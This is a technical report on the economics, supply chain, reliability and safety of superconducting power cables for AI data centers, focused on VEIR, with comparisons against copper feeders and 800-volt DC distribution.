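A 100-metre link that delivers 3 megawatts at 800 volts carries 3.75 kiloamperes through each of its two poles, so it needs

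3.75 × 100 × 2 = 750 kA-m

At $150 per kA-m, this conductor costs $112,500, and at $50 it would cost $37,500. But designers run tape below its limit, so the 40 tapes per pole calculated earlier have a combined critical current of 4.8 kiloamperes. That raises the total to 960 kA-m and the price to $144,000 at the $150 rate.

The table compares the tape needed to carry 3 megawatts at 800 volts DC with the copper it would replace. The copper follows the earlier sizing rule (at most 1 percent voltage loss and 2.1 amperes per square millimetre) and costs an assumed $12,000 a tonne.

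| Length of route | Copper | Price of copper | Tape at $150 per kA-m | Tape at $50 per kA-m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.2 t | $38,000 | $144,000 | $48,000 |
| 200 m | 11.6 t | $139,000 | $288,000 | $96,000 |
| 500 m | 72 t | $867,000 | $720,000 | $240,000 |

At today's price, the tape for a 100-metre run costs almost four times as much as the copper, but for a 500-metre run it costs less. The two cost the same at about 415 metres, or at about 1.2 kilometres if the designer accepts a 3 percent voltage loss. These prices cover only the bare conductor, and a superconducting cable needs far more additional equipment than a copper one.

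### The price of an installed system

*Solving Data Center Power Bottlenecks*, prepared by the prospective supplier Aether, assumes a price of $453.33 per kA-m for finished cable, measured along the route. Aether's feeders have two poles, so each metre of route contains two metres of conductor. Measured by length of conductor, the price is about $227 per kA-m, or about one and a half times the price of tape.

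At Aether's price, the cable for a 100-metre, 3-megawatt link would cost $170,000. Tape would account for $144,000 of that, leaving $26,000 for the cryostat, assembly and any profit, which is probably too little. Aether's price rises in proportion to the current, but a cryostat costs nearly the same whether it contains 80 tapes or several hundred, so the price is more believable for the very large feeders that Aether wants to build.

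Aether also compares complete systems for its 75-megawatt example. It gives a capital cost of $8.5 million for the superconducting feeders and $9.2 million for copper. However, the cable alone accounts for the whole $8.5 million:

75 MW × 200 m × $566.67 per megawatt-metre = $8.5 million

Aether states that its capital costs include terminations, the cooling plant and installation, but its figures leave no money for them. The plant has to remove 17 kilowatts of heat. At more than about $41 per watt, its cost alone would cancel the $0.7 million advantage, and refrigerators for these temperatures usually cost more than that. The copper price is also hard to check. It comes to about $57,000 per tonne, nearly five times the assumed price of the metal, so most of it must be for other materials and labor that Aether doesn't itemize.

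A small link is also at a disadvantage because it needs a refrigerator, backup cooling, controls and terminations at both ends, even if it is only 50 metres long. VEIR could spread some of these costs by cooling several cables with one plant, but each cable would still need its own terminations.

### What have the economic studies found?

The most detailed public cost comparison is for a grid cable. In *Economic Feasibility Study of using High Temperature Superconducting cables*, Yuan, Venuturumilli and colleagues (2018) examined a British substation that needed more capacity. The University of Bath did the study with Western Power Distribution, the local network company. The conventional solution was to build two new 132,000-volt connections with transformers for £13.5 million. The alternative was to replace one of these connections with a superconducting cable up to 5 kilometres long, bringing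 power at 11,000 volts from a neighboring substation.

The superconducting connection alone cost £16.3 million, more than the entire conventional solution. Including the remaining conventional connection as a backup brought the total to £23.3 million, almost 75 percent more than the conventional solution. The £16.3 million included cooling with a backup, switchgear, a device to limit fault currents, transport and installation. The loads in the study imply a capacity of about 40 megavolt-amperes (roughly 40 megawatts). At that capacity, the installed system cost about £520 per kA-m, counting all three phases.

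Energy savings made almost no difference to the cost comparison. The researchers estimated that losses in the conventional solution would cost about £45,000 a year, and that running the superconducting one would cost about £34,000. That saving of less than £11,000 a year can't repay the superconducting solution's extra £9.8 million. The researchers left out maintenance, assuming it would cost the same for both.

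The final project report, Western Power Distribution's *Superconducting Cables – Network Feasibility Study* (2017), calculated that the superconducting connection would have to cost 49 percent of the conventional solution, or about £6.6 million, to be competitive. Yuan and colleagues forecast that a 5-kilometre link could reach this point in ten years if superconducting materials kept getting 10 percent cheaper each year. That is optimistic, because the price of the whole connection would have to fall at nearly that rate. If the cooling, switchgear and installation cost more than £6.6 million, the connection would be too expensive even if the tape were free.

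The two estimates for data centers are less detailed. Judge describes a 2022 paper in which Xiao-Yuan Chen of Sichuan Normal University and Boyang Shen of the University of Cambridge designed a branching network of superconducting busbars. They estimated that these would cost about 15 times as much as conventional ones and take 17 years to pay for themselves, assuming racks of 10 kilowatts.

In October 2025, Judge wrote that the payback time could now be around five years because engineers were planning racks of more than 500 kilowatts, fusion companies' orders had increased tape production, and tape had become cheaper. He expected a shorter payback if the busbars let an operator avoid medium-voltage equipment or convert to DC distribution.

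Cheaper tape explains only part of the change. If superconducting busbars cost 15 times as much as conventional ones and the extra cost takes 17 years to recover, the annual saving is about 82 percent of the price of a conventional busbar. Even if the price of the whole system fell by 10 percent a year for three years, it would still be about 11 times the conventional price, and the payback would take about 12 years. For a five-year payback, the price would have to fall to about five times the conventional price, or the savings would have to grow.

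Denser racks could help, because one cryostat and one cooling plant would then serve more computers. But they don't increase the energy saved per ampere if the copper carries the same current per square millimetre. Judge published no calculation, electricity price or busbar length for the five-year estimate, so the figure is an informed guess and a weak basis for a purchase.

Energy savings alone also don't justify a link like VEIR's over a short distance. Under the earlier assumptions, a 100-metre, 3-megawatt superconducting link saves about 20 kilowatts at constant full load, worth about $7,000 a year at Aether's electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Recovering the $106,000 cost difference between tape and copper would take 15 years, excluding the cost of any cooling equipment.

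### When could avoided construction justify the price?

The operator has to save money on something other than electricity, and opening sooner could be worth the most. The sales estimate discussed earlier implies that the 13 Vera Rubin racks a 3-megawatt cable can supply cost at least $65 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each idle week costs about $250,000, which is more than the price of the tape for a 100-metre link. An operator who could switch on the racks a few weeks sooner might therefore accept a very expensive cable.

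This works only if installing copper delays the opening, rather than the wait for a grid connection, transformers or chips. The first buyers may lose time, because their contractors and inspectors will be new to the equipment.

Saving space can also be valuable. According to DataCentreNews UK, a study of superconducting busways from Tokamak Energy, which wants to sell the technology, found up to 3.5 times the power density of conventional ones. That could let operators fit more computers into the same building. The extra space is worth little to an operator who already uses all the power the site can draw, unless the more compact layout makes the building smaller and cheaper.

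Trenching matters most between buildings. Nexans' *Data centers of the future* describes a 300-megawatt, 33,000-volt superconducting cable that replaces 36 copper cables of 600 square millimetres each. Nexans, which makes both kinds of cable, says this reduces civil works and installation time. The copper in those 36 cables would cost about $2,300 per metre of route at the assumed price. The superconducting tape would cost about $5,900 per metre, with a 20 percent margin and counting the shields that an AC cable needs.

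The operator would therefore need to save at least $3,600 per metre, plus the cost of the cryostat and cooling, on digging, ducts and labor. That is possible under busy roads or existing buildings, where a wide trench is expensive or won't fit. It is much less likely on an open campus, where contractors are already digging trenches for pipes and other cables.

By Western Power Distribution's figures, laying the cables made up 30 percent of the conventional solution's cost, civil works at the substation 12 percent and land 4 percent. The superconducting option still cost more, because the work it avoided would have cost less than the cable system. But a fully superconducting solution needed only 150 to 200 square metres of land, compared with 3,500 to 4,000 for the conventional one, which can't be built if no site of that size is available.

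### Who makes the tape?

VEIR buys its tape but hasn't publicly named a manufacturer. Congruent Ventures' *VEIR*, an investor's profile of the company, refers to "commercial superconducting tape" without identifying who makes it.

VEIR has a limited choice of tape suppliers. Zhao and colleagues count about 15 manufacturers worldwide. Four of them produce more than half of the tape: Faraday Factory Japan, Fujikura in Japan, Shanghai Superconductor in China and S-Innovation in Russia. All four use pulsed laser deposition, in which a laser vaporizes the superconducting material so that it settles on the ribbon as a thin film.

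American production is smaller. SuperPower, which belongs to Japan's Furukawa Electric, makes tape in New York State, according to World Nuclear News' *UK fusion firm Tokamak signs superconducting tape agreement with Furukawa*. MetOx is working toward producing 2,000 kilometres a year at its Houston factory, according to Enterprise League's company profile, *MetOx International*. It also plans a factory in North Carolina with five times that capacity.

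The Danish cable company Subra bought the tape maker THEVA in April 2026. Jendrischik reports that THEVA, based near Munich, has Germany's only series production of REBCO tape, and that Subra now makes both tape and cable. Subra also raised €50 million. Owning a tape factory gives Subra more control over price and supply than VEIR has, but Subra has to pay for the factory even when orders are low. The purchase could make THEVA a less attractive supplier for other cable companies, though there is no public evidence that VEIR was a customer.

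### How many links could a year's tape supply?

Uptime put global output at around 10,000 kilometres a year in 2025, and Tech.eu's *Balderton and Vsquared back Italy’s Suprema with €25M for superconducting tape* (2026) gave the same figure for capacity in December 2026. Neither specified the tape's width. Zhao and colleagues estimated a capacity of more than 5,000 kilometres of 12-millimetre tape, which manufacturers can slit into 15,000 kilometres of the 4-millimetre tape used in the calculations here.

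A 100-metre, 3-megawatt link needs 80 tapes, or 8 kilometres in total, plus a few percent because the tapes run in a spiral. Ignoring that extra length, a year's output could supply this many links:

| Annual output of 4 mm tape | Number of 100 m links | Combined capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 1,250 | 3.75 GW |
| 15,000 km | 1,875 | 5.6 GW |

That is plenty for VEIR's first projects, since ten links would need only 80 kilometres of tape. But a 1-gigawatt campus that used two 100-metre feeders for every 3-megawatt load would need about 5,300 kilometres, more than half of the lower estimate. With 200-metre feeders, the campus would need more than the entire lower estimate.

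Some supply figures look larger because manufacturers measure capacity under different conditions. Faraday Factory Japan's *Faraday Factory announces it has delivered over 5,000 km of high-temperature superconductor* (2024) equates 5,000 kilometres with 1 billion ampere-metres, or 200 amperes per tape. That is close to what Faraday's tape carries in a fusion magnet at 20 K. At 77 K, the company specifies an average of just over 130 amperes, so using the 200-ampere figure for data center cables would overestimate the supply by about 50%.

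### Competing with fusion

The superconducting tape industry has grown so large because of fusion companies, which wind the tape into powerful magnets that confine hot plasma. Their orders have paid for new factories, but they buy so much tape that they could leave little for anyone else.

In September 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced that it had placed the largest single order of HTS tape so far with Fujikura, for its planned ARC power plants. Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026) reported that deliveries could begin within one to two years and that Fujikura is expanding its factory. The order is about equal to the lower estimate of how much tape the world can make in a year.

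Fusion power will add to demand for the tape. UA.News' *Proxima Fusion explores superconducting tape production in Germany* reported that Proxima, a German company, needs about 20,000 kilometres for a demonstration machine and another 40,000 for each power plant. Proxima and Fujikura are studying a €140 million factory in Germany that could make 5,000 kilometres a year by 2030, so supplying one power plant would take eight years of its full output.

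Other industrial users want tape too. Faraday Factory Japan (2025) is supplying Vision Electric with tape for a 600-metre busbar that will carry 200,000 amperes at an aluminum smelter in Hamburg. Before any margin, the busbar needs 120,000 kA-m of tape, the same amount as 160 of the 3-megawatt links.

Small buyers can still get tape when factories are busy, but large ones may have to wait. In July 2024, Faraday said it had sold most of that year's capacity and was accepting new orders for tens of kilometres, enough for a few links. It put potential demand for 2025 and 2026 at more than three times its capacity. Faraday had a commercial reason to encourage early orders, but Tech.eu also reports that demand has outpaced supply.

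VEIR could protect itself by ordering tape early. Enough for 100 links would cost about $14 million at $150 per kA-m, or 13 percent of its new funding. But VEIR would be buying at today's price before it has announced a customer, and the tape may get cheaper.

The standard test for superconducting tape is far more useful to VEIR than to fusion companies. Tokamak Energy complains that manufacturers routinely test tape at 77 K with no external magnetic field, which shows little about how it will perform in a fusion magnet. Those conditions are close to the ones in a data center cable. The test can still miss defects, however. Tokamak Energy describes a customer who returned a large batch after its layers separated too easily during cable or coil manufacturing, a weakness that no existing test measures reliably.

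### Does the tape depend on China?

The rare earth in REBCO is usually yttrium or gadolinium. China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths and placed export controls on both elements in 2025, according to UA.News. Breakthrough Journal's *Why Fusion Power Tomorrow Needs Industrial Capacity Today* reports that the United States gets 93 percent of its yttrium from China and the price of yttrium oxide rose 4,400 percent between April and November 2025.

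The price of yttrium hardly affects the price of a cable, because the superconducting film is so thin. A 2-micrometre film on a 4-millimetre tape contains about 7 milligrams of yttrium per metre. Zhao and colleagues say less than half of the raw material used in laser deposition ends up in the film, so a link with 8 kilometres of tape might take about 140 grams of yttrium oxide. Even at $1,000 per kilogram, the oxide would cost $140.

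Uptime was therefore right to call raw material prices a minor risk. A refusal to export yttrium would be more serious, because a factory can't make tape without yttrium or a substitute. The quantities are small enough to stockpile, since by the same calculation 10,000 kilometres of tape would require less than 200 kilograms of yttrium oxide.

The tape supply also depends on factories in China. Shanghai Superconductor is among the largest producers. In August 2026, it and another Chinese manufacturer, Eastern Superconducting, joined a national fusion company's consortium to develop superconducting magnets, as reported in DIGITIMES's *China fusion consortium targets 25T superconducting magnet prototype by 2030* (2026). If Chinese fusion projects use more of the Chinese tape, or trade restrictions block exports, VEIR will have to compete harder for tape from Japan and the United States.

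## Is it reliable and safe enough for a data center?

A superconducting feeder carries power only while its pumps, refrigerator or nitrogen supply, sensors and controls keep working, so its reliability depends largely on that equipment, whereas a copper feeder needs little attention once installed. *Superconducting high-power cables and lines* (Noe, Puig and colleagues, 2026), a review written by researchers and suppliers, including VEIR, also notes that these cables are of limited use for restarting a site after a blackout, because their cooling needs electricity first.

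Data centers already depend on active equipment. *The What, Where, and Why of High-Temperature Superconducting Feeders in Data Centers* compares a superconducting feeder's cooling plant with chilled-water systems and the auxiliary equipment of generators. Liquid-cooled AI racks have a similar weakness, since their chips overheat quickly if the coolant stops. But a cooling failure in a feeder can cut power to many racks at once.

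### What happens if the cooling fails at full load?

The time available to react depends on how fast the cable warms. Take a 100-metre, 3-megawatt cable with 40 tapes per pole and 100 kilograms of liquid nitrogen. At about 79.8 K, its critical current falls to the 3,750 amperes it carries at full load. If the nitrogen is at 70 K when the cooling fails, it can warm by 9.8 degrees before the margin is gone. The time this takes is

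t = m × C × ΔT / Q

where m is the mass of nitrogen, C its specific heat and Q the heat entering it.

| Failure | Heat entering the nitrogen | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator stops, but the pump keeps running | 880 W into 100 kg | 37 minutes |
| The pump stops too, so heat from the leads collects at the ends | 340 W into 10 kg at each end | 10 minutes |
| The cryostat loses its vacuum | 10,700 W into 100 kg | 3 minutes |

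The last two rows assume that each termination holds 10 kilograms of nitrogen and that a failed vacuum raises the heat leak to 100 watts per metre. Real cables will differ, but a stopped pump or a lost vacuum leaves much less time than a stopped refrigerator.

Sensors have to detect the problem first. On a long cable, a temperature rise where the nitrogen enters takes time to reach the far end, which is normally the warmest part. Noe and colleagues describe how the operators of the AmpaCity cable in Essen programmed its controls to analyze slow trends and warn before any temperature crossed its alarm limit.

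The controls then start a standby pump or refrigerator. If that fails, the operator moves the load to another feeder. If the two feeders normally share the load equally, the current in the second one immediately doubles and its leads let in about a third more heat, so its cooling plant needs enough spare capacity to remove the extra heat.

If no other feeder can take the whole load, the operator can gain time by pausing some of the computing. The cable can safely carry half its normal current up to about 85 K, as long as pressure keeps the nitrogen liquid. In the first case in the table, halving the load would add about 20 minutes. After that, the operator has to switch the cable off, because the thin copper on its tapes would overheat within seconds if it had to carry the current.

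The cooling plant therefore needs backup power and spare machines, just as the servers' own cooling does. Ishikari, a Japanese project described below, had two main refrigerators and two smaller ones for recovering from a short power cut or a breakdown. Noe and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which a refrigerator provides the normal cooling and stored nitrogen takes over during faults and maintenance.

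### Can a busbar stay cold for days?

According to Judge, manufacturers say their busbars can stay cold and fully operational for several days if the nitrogen supply stops. That is much longer than the times in the table, mainly because boiling nitrogen absorbs far more heat than nitrogen that only warms up.

At 880 watts, a cable boils off about 370 kilograms of nitrogen a day. The 100 kilograms in the example would last only about six hours, even if all of it did useful cooling. If Vision Electric's 200-millimetre busbar had an inner pipe 150 millimetres across, 100 metres of it could hold about 1.4 tonnes, enough for almost four days. The tapes would probably be exposed before all the liquid boiled away, so the usable time would be shorter.

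The claim is therefore believable for a wide busbar that can boil and vent its nitrogen safely, or for any cable with a large reserve tank, but it doesn't apply to a slim, pressurized cable without a reserve or to a cryostat that has lost its vacuum. Judge cites no test. A convincing test would stop the nitrogen supply at full load and record the temperature at the leads and along the tapes until the protection equipment cut the current.

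### Why is a short circuit hard to stop?

In a short circuit, current flows from one pole to the other without passing through the computers. A copper feeder that loses 1 percent of its voltage at full load has enough resistance to limit this current to 100 times normal. A superconducting cable doesn't provide even that limit until it quenches. The power supplies and batteries may limit the current, but the cable's inductance, its magnetic opposition to a change in current, only slows the rise:

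rate of rise = V / L

where V is the voltage and L is the inductance. If a 100-metre cable has an inductance of 20 microhenries, the current at 800 volts can rise by 40 amperes every microsecond. It would climb from 3,750 amperes to the cable's critical current of 4,800 in about 26 microseconds.

Direct current is also harder to interrupt. Alternating current falls to zero twice each cycle, and ordinary breakers use those moments to put out the arc that forms as their contacts open. Lee and colleagues explain that direct current has no such moments, so arcs last longer and conventional AC breakers and fuses are ineffective. Semiconductor breakers can act much faster, but their cost, electrical losses, heat and long-term reliability still need work. Copper systems that distribute 800 volts DC have the same problem.

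Some designers use the quench to limit the current. Noe and colleagues describe a 10-metre DC link that Airbus built for an experimental aircraft power system. It carries 1,700 amperes at 300 volts, and Airbus designed it to hold a fault below 5,000 amperes within 10 milliseconds. In tests, the quenched tapes developed 15 volts per metre. At that rate, a two-pole cable 27 metres long would oppose 800 volts, so most data center feeders would be long enough.

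The tapes can't do this for long. At 5,000 amperes and 15 volts per metre, they would produce 75,000 watts of heat per metre. That would warm Airbus's tapes by up to 40 degrees in 10 milliseconds and could destroy them within a fraction of a second. The Essen cable had a separate superconducting fault current limiter. According to a presentation by Soika, it was designed to reduce a 20,000-ampere fault to less than 5,000 amperes, but for only 100 milliseconds, so a breaker still has to disconnect the circuit in that time.

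A quench at a single weak spot adds too little resistance to limit a fault current. Its heat can also enlarge the damaged area until the conductor fails (Hott, 2003, *Application Fields of High-Temperature Superconductors*).

Designers can instead add enough copper for the cable to survive until an ordinary breaker opens. A cable developed for Munich can withstand 40,000 amperes for one second. The extra metal makes the cable heavier and can make it wider. VEIR hasn't said which approach it uses.

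### How long would a repair take?

Technicians can replace some parts while the cable keeps running. In Essen, switching between the two nitrogen pumps changed the temperature by less than 1 degree. On a cable in Shenzhen, China, technicians can swap refrigerator parts during operation.

A fault inside the cable takes much longer to repair. Technicians have to switch the cable off, remove the nitrogen and let the cable warm before they can open it. After the repair, they restore the vacuum and dry the inside with warm nitrogen gas, because any moisture would freeze. They then cool the cable with progressively colder gas, fill it with liquid nitrogen and chill the liquid below its boiling point. At Ishikari, building a joint on site took about two weeks. A data center could wait longer if it had no spare parts or needed specialists from the supplier.

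Longer repairs make it more likely that a second feeder fails before the first is back. If two independent feeders each fail once every T days and take r days to repair, both are out of service for roughly this share of the time:

U = (r / T)²

If each fails once in ten years and repairs take two days, both would be down for an average of about 9 seconds a year. With three-week repairs, that rises to about 17 minutes. The ten-year interval is only an assumption, but at any failure rate, making repairs ten times as long multiplies the time both are down by a hundred.

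The formula also assumes that the feeders fail independently. If one failure in a hundred disabled both, perhaps because they shared a cooling plant, that would add another 30 minutes a year. Separate cooling plants could therefore matter more than small improvements to the cable.

### Does one large cable concentrate the risk?

*Transforming Data Centers*, a supplier's press release on lifePR, calls 60,000 amperes a realistic current for a superconductor, enough to deliver about 50 megawatts at 800 volts. If one cable carried all that power, its failure would cut off about 220 Vera Rubin racks running at their maximum design power.

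Carrying the same current would take about 165 large copper cables in each direction. A fault in one could trip the breaker for many of the others, but an electrician could disconnect the damaged cable and return the rest to service. If a single superconducting cable fails, it has to stay off until technicians repair it.

A failure in one of VEIR's 3-megawatt cables would affect only about 13 racks. But if many such cables shared one cooling plant to save electricity and money, a failure of that plant could stop all of them.

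Duplicate routes don't necessarily reduce the space saving, because an operator would duplicate important copper feeders too. Under the earlier assumptions, a 3-megawatt copper route 200 metres long is about 1 metre wide, so two take up 2 metres. Two superconducting busbars, each 200 millimetres across, take up 0.4 metres, which saves 80 percent of the width. If the operator doesn't trust the new technology and keeps copper as the second route, the total is 1.2 metres and the saving falls to 40 percent. The first buyers may well choose this arrangement, so early installations could save much less space than in VEIR's comparisons. The duplicate cooling plants also take up space.

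### How dangerous is liquid nitrogen?

Bud Vos, chief executive of the tape maker MetOx, called liquid nitrogen "benign" in Data Center Frontier's *Superconducting the AI Era*. It isn't toxic and doesn't burn, and the food industry handles it routinely. But a large leak can suffocate people by displacing oxygen.

One litre of the liquid becomes about 690 litres of gas at room temperature. Air normally contains 20.9 percent oxygen, and US workplace safety guidance treats anything below 19.5 percent as deficient. If nitrogen mixes evenly with the air in an unventilated room, the oxygen level in percent becomes

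O = 20.9 × e^(−v / V)

where v is the volume of nitrogen gas released and V is the volume of the room. The 100 kilograms in the example cable would produce about 86 cubic metres of gas. In an electrical room of 1,000 cubic metres, that would lower the oxygen level to 19.2 percent. In a hall of 10,000 cubic metres, it would still be 20.7 percent.

Cold nitrogen is heavier than the surrounding air, so before it mixes evenly it can collect in trenches, in pits and under raised floors. The oxygen level there could be far lower than the room's average, and people may lose consciousness without warning. Judge considers suffocation from a sudden leak highly unlikely, which seems reasonable for a small cable in a large, ventilated hall. A cable connected to a tank holding several tonnes of nitrogen could release much more, so it needs valves that stop the flow automatically.

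Liquid nitrogen trapped between two closed valves is another danger. As it warms, its pressure can reach hundreds of atmospheres and burst the pipe. Each section that can trap liquid needs a relief valve, with a pipe that carries the gas outdoors.

Liquid nitrogen and the metal it cools can also cause severe cold burns. Water can condense or freeze on poorly insulated terminations and drip onto electrical equipment. On exposed metal near 77 K, air condenses into an oxygen-rich liquid that makes other materials burn more fiercely. Operators can control these hazards with oxygen alarms, ventilation, insulation and training, but many data center technicians have never worked with cryogenic liquids. In the United States, the fire code NFPA 55 covers the storage and use of these liquids.

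### Which standards apply?

The international standard IEC 63075 sets out tests for superconducting AC cables. In 2021, a Korean cable became the first to pass the standard's full series of type tests. DC cables have no equivalent standard, and Noe and colleagues say the industry needs one. VEIR could still test a DC cable thoroughly, but a buyer would find it harder to compare the results with another supplier's.

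In October 2025, Judge understood that the Open Compute Project, through which technology companies share data center designs, was forming a group to write superconductor specifications. The organization's 2026 work has concentrated on conventional equipment. The Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) announced an approved overview of low-voltage DC distribution and a new power distribution project, but none of the approved documents it lists is a specification for superconducting cables.

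The rules for 800 volts DC are also unfinished. In July, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA published version 0.3 of a specification for transformers that convert medium-voltage AC directly to 800 volts DC. Diario TI's *Google, Microsoft y Nvidia coordinan en OCP la transición a 800 VDC* reported in August that the industry still had to settle fault protection, arcs, insulation, grounding and certification. According to Converge Digest, the safety company UL Solutions is leading a review of the gaps in existing codes, together with the equipment makers ABB and Eaton. The US manufacturers' association NEMA has issued guidance on DC power in data centers that covers fault protection and maintenance, according to EC&M's *NEMA Issues Guidance on DC Power Systems for Data Centers*.

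This work will help VEIR by making 800-volt equipment more familiar to engineers and inspectors. It won't establish how much warning a cable should give before it quenches, or how to prove that its cooling is reliable. The first customers will probably have to agree on these requirements with VEIR, their insurers and local officials. Judge expects work on public standards for superconducting distribution to be possible by 2027.

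### What is the record of utility cables?

Early failures involved the cryostat, as in Detroit, or the cooling system. Engineers in Copenhagen found their cooling system too unreliable and too hard to maintain for continuous use. Later projects did much better.

| Cable | Length | Rating | Service | Problems that Noe and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 120 m | 24 kV, 100 MVA | Installed 2001, never energized | Leaks in two of three cables |
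| Copenhagen | 30 m | 30 kV, 2,000 A | Field test from 2001 | Unreliable cooling |
| Albany, New York | 350 m | 34.5 kV, 800 A | Demonstration from 2006 | None |
| Columbus, Ohio | 200 m | 13.2 kV, 3,000 A | Demonstration from 2006 | None |
| Long Island, New York | 600 m | 138 kV, 2,400 A | Demonstration from 2008 | None |
| Essen | 1,000 m | 10 kV, 2,300 A | 2014 to 2021 | Small leaks at the terminations, frozen moisture in vacuum pumps |
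| Shingal, South Korea | 1,056 m | 23 kV, 1,260 A | Since 2019 | None |
| Chicago | 200 m | 12 kV, 3,000 A | Since 2020 or 2021 | None |
| Montparnasse, Paris | Two cables of 60 m | 1.5 kV DC, 3,500 A each | Since 2024 | None |

According to the Uptime Institute, utilities removed the early test cables after a demonstration period, but the Shingal, Chicago and Montparnasse cables were still in service in August 2025. The Essen project was due to last two years, but the utility extended it to seven because the cable worked so well. Noe and colleagues say that nobody has reported a superconducting cable degrading since Detroit.

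That is good evidence that the tapes and cryostats can last for years. But companies that built the cables wrote much of the review, and "none" in the table means only that the review mentions no problem. Some cables also ran far below their limits. Shingal's highest reported current was about 300 amperes, less than a quarter of its rating. A 1.2-kilometre cable in Shanghai was tested harder, carrying 2,160 of its rated 2,200 amperes during a summer heat wave.

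The record is also too short to show that failures are rare. The Essen, Shingal, Chicago and Montparnasse cables and the two Chinese cables had roughly 25 years of combined service by 2025. Even if none had failed, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 12 percent per cable per year. An average of one failure per cable every ten years would still be consistent with this record.

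### Has one ever supplied a data center?

Japan's Ishikari project came closest, laying a 500-metre underground DC cable between a solar power plant and an internet data center in Hokkaido. The cable had a capacity of 5,000 amperes at 20,000 volts. Engineers also built a 1-kilometre test line.

But the cable has no record of long service. *Electrical Tests and Current Distribution of 500-m-Long DC Superconducting Power Cable* (Chikumoto, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers completed two cooling tests in 2015 and then left the system shut down for six years. They cooled it again in 2021, partly to check for damage from a magnitude 6.7 earthquake. Ishikari shows that engineers can connect a superconducting cable to a data center site, but not that the cable can supply servers continuously.

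### How far does this experience carry over?

Vos argues that years of use by utilities should give data center operators confidence. That experience is reasonable evidence for the basic technology, because VEIR's cable also uses HTS tape, a cryostat and liquid nitrogen. It is weaker evidence for VEIR's own terminations, controls and cooling, which none of these utilities used.

Most utility cables carry medium-voltage AC between two substations where trained staff control access, and the grid can often supply customers by another route if a cable fails. A feeder in a server hall would carry low-voltage DC close to people and expensive computers. It may also need branches to many racks, and each branch adds leads that let in heat and joints that can leak.

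Montparnasse is the most relevant example. Its two cables carry low-voltage DC over a short distance, and their combined load rises from 5 to 10.5 megawatts when trains accelerate. AI computers can change their power draw faster and more often, but VEIR's customers would still learn more from several years of reliable service there than from another lightly loaded AC cable. By August 2025, the Paris cables had been running for less than two years.

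## What else could do the same job?

An operator whose copper feeders have become too bulky can usually raise the voltage instead of cooling the conductor to −196 °C. NVIDIA and dozens of equipment makers are developing 800 V DC distribution for dense AI racks. This kind of distribution system is the main rival to VEIR's cable, though the cable could also connect to one.

### How does 800 V DC reach the rack?

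*800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes three designs that differ mainly in where the operator converts AC to DC. The most centralized design does this outside the data hall.

| Stage | What the equipment does | Size of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Power block, usually outdoors | Converts medium-voltage AC to 800 V DC | 4.8 MW |
| Main busduct | Carries the current into the hall | 6,000 A (4.8 MW) |
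| Row busway | Distributes the current along a row of racks | 1,250 A (1 MW) |
| Cable to the rack | Connects the busway to one rack | 125 A (100 kW) |
| Power shelf in the rack | Lowers 800 volts to 54 | 90 kW |

A Vera Rubin rack at its 227-kilowatt maximum draws 284 amperes at 800 volts, so it needs at least three of the 125-ampere cables. Later racks will skip the 54-volt stage. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes a converter for the Kyber rack that lowers 800 volts to about 12 volts right beside the chip.

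One of the two options for the power block is a transformer rectifier unit, which uses an ordinary transformer to lower the voltage and then a rectifier to turn AC into DC. Both parts are mature, and Huntington and Tu consider this approach practical for blocks of about 5 megawatts.

A solid-state transformer replaces the ordinary transformer with electronic switches and much smaller transformers. *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models one that converts 10,000 volts AC to 800 volts DC. A chain of modules shares the high voltage, and each module rectifies its share to DC. The module then turns the DC into rapidly alternating current, passes it through a small transformer and rectifies it again. The modules' combined output supplies the 800-volt bus.

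The rapid switching makes the transformers smaller. For a smoothly alternating voltage, the voltage across a transformer winding is

V = 4.44 × f × N × B × A

where f is the frequency, N is the number of turns, B is the peak magnetic field in the core and A is the core's cross-section. At 6,000 cycles per second instead of 60, the core could be 100 times smaller in cross-section for the same voltage, turns and field. Real designs gain less, because cores heat up more at high frequencies.

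Xu and colleagues simulated their system with a month of operating data from a data center in Taicang, China, and found that it used less energy than a conventional power chain with an uninterruptible power supply. A simulation can't show how long the hardware will last, though, and Lee and colleagues write that solid-state transformers need to become more reliable before they can fully replace ordinary ones. Most commercial solid-state transformers accept only about 15,000 volts, while many large AI campuses distribute power at 34,500 volts. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of these transformers around 2029.

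The other two designs keep the building's AC supply. A "power center" at the end of a row converts up to 2 megawatts and feeds an 800-volt busway above the racks. A "power rack" stands beside the computers and converts about 660 kilowatts for them.

### How much does the higher voltage save?

Inside the rack, moving from the usual 54 volts to 800 volts cuts current 15-fold and heat 220-fold, as calculated earlier. Most feeders in the building already run at 480 volts AC, so switching them to 800 V DC saves far less. To deliver 1 megawatt, a three-phase AC feeder needs about 1,200 amperes in each of three conductors, while a DC feeder needs 1,250 amperes in each of two. At the same current per square millimetre, the DC feeder uses about 30 percent less copper. On long routes, where voltage loss determines the conductors' thickness, it uses about half as much copper as the AC feeder.

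Switching to 800 V DC hardly changes the current in each conductor of these feeders, because three-phase AC already divides the load among three conductors. StorageReview is therefore wrong to suggest that "doubling" the voltage greatly reduces the current. A long, heavily loaded feeder is still bulky at 800 volts, so VEIR's cables still have some use there.

The change also doesn't save energy everywhere. With a power rack, one cabinet converts AC to 800 volts and the next converts 800 volts to 54, while an ordinary AC rack does the whole conversion in its own power shelves. The power rack's main benefit is that it leaves more space for computers. Delta Electronics' *Delta's Power, Cooling and Microgrid Solutions Showcased at NVIDIA GTC* (2026) lists an AC-to-DC efficiency of up to 98 percent for the company's power rack, so this one conversion wastes about as much power as a long copper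 feeder.

### Who was using it by late 2026?

Many companies support 800 V DC, but most AI data centers still distributed AC in late 2026. Huntington and Tu call AC at 480 volts the default for NVIDIA's racks and expect the two systems to coexist for the foreseeable future.

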